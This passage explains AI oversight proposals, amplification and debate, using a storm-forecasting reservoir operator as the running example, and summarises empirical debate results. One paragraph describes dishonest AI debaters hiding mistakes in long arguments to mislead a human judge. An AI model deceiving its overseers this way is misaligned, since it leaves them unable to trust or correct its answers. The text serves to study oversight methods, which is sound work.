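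### Helping the overseer forecast for herself

The overseer can also use AI systems to improve her own forecast instead of replacing it. Christiano calls his proposal for this *amplification*. The overseer divides a hard question into easier ones, gives them to several copies of an AI and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce the combined answers with less computation, and the overseer uses copies of the new AI for the next round.

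Suppose an operator first puts the chance of a heavy storm at 5%. She asks one assistant how likely the storm is to reach the valley and another how likely it is to be heavy if it does. Both answers are 50%, so she raises her forecast to 25% and releases the water. She can also have a third assistant check whether the gauges are working, which might reveal the branch.

But mistakes in the parts can combine. If the first two assistants had each said 25%, she would have estimated about 6% and held the water. She could also fail to ask about the gauges. And some good forecasts may not divide into questions a person can follow. A neural network might predict storms from faint patterns in thousands of old weather maps, with no simple reason an assistant could report. The operator would have to accept the network's forecast or do without it.

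In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human decides who wins. The idea is that a judge who could not find a mistake herself may recognise it when an opponent points it out. If one AI tells the operator that the chance of a heavy storm is 5%, the other can win by producing the upstream readings that contradict it.

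In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote passages to the judges. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These results are encouraging, but each story contained the answer, and a quotation could often settle the question. Debaters arguing about a forecast can't quote a record of the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet.

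Debate can also fail when the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could exploit this by making long arguments whose mistakes were hard to locate. If a forecast depends on hundreds of small assumptions about rainfall, soil and river flow, dishonest debaters can hide a mistake in any of them.

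In case B, the operator knows something that neither AI has noticed. If she adopts the AI's forecast, that knowledge is lost. If she instead judges a debate between the two AIs, she can ask both why the gauge reads zero and tell them about the branch. But she still has to trust her own estimate of 30% when two systems that usually forecast better than she does agree on 2%.
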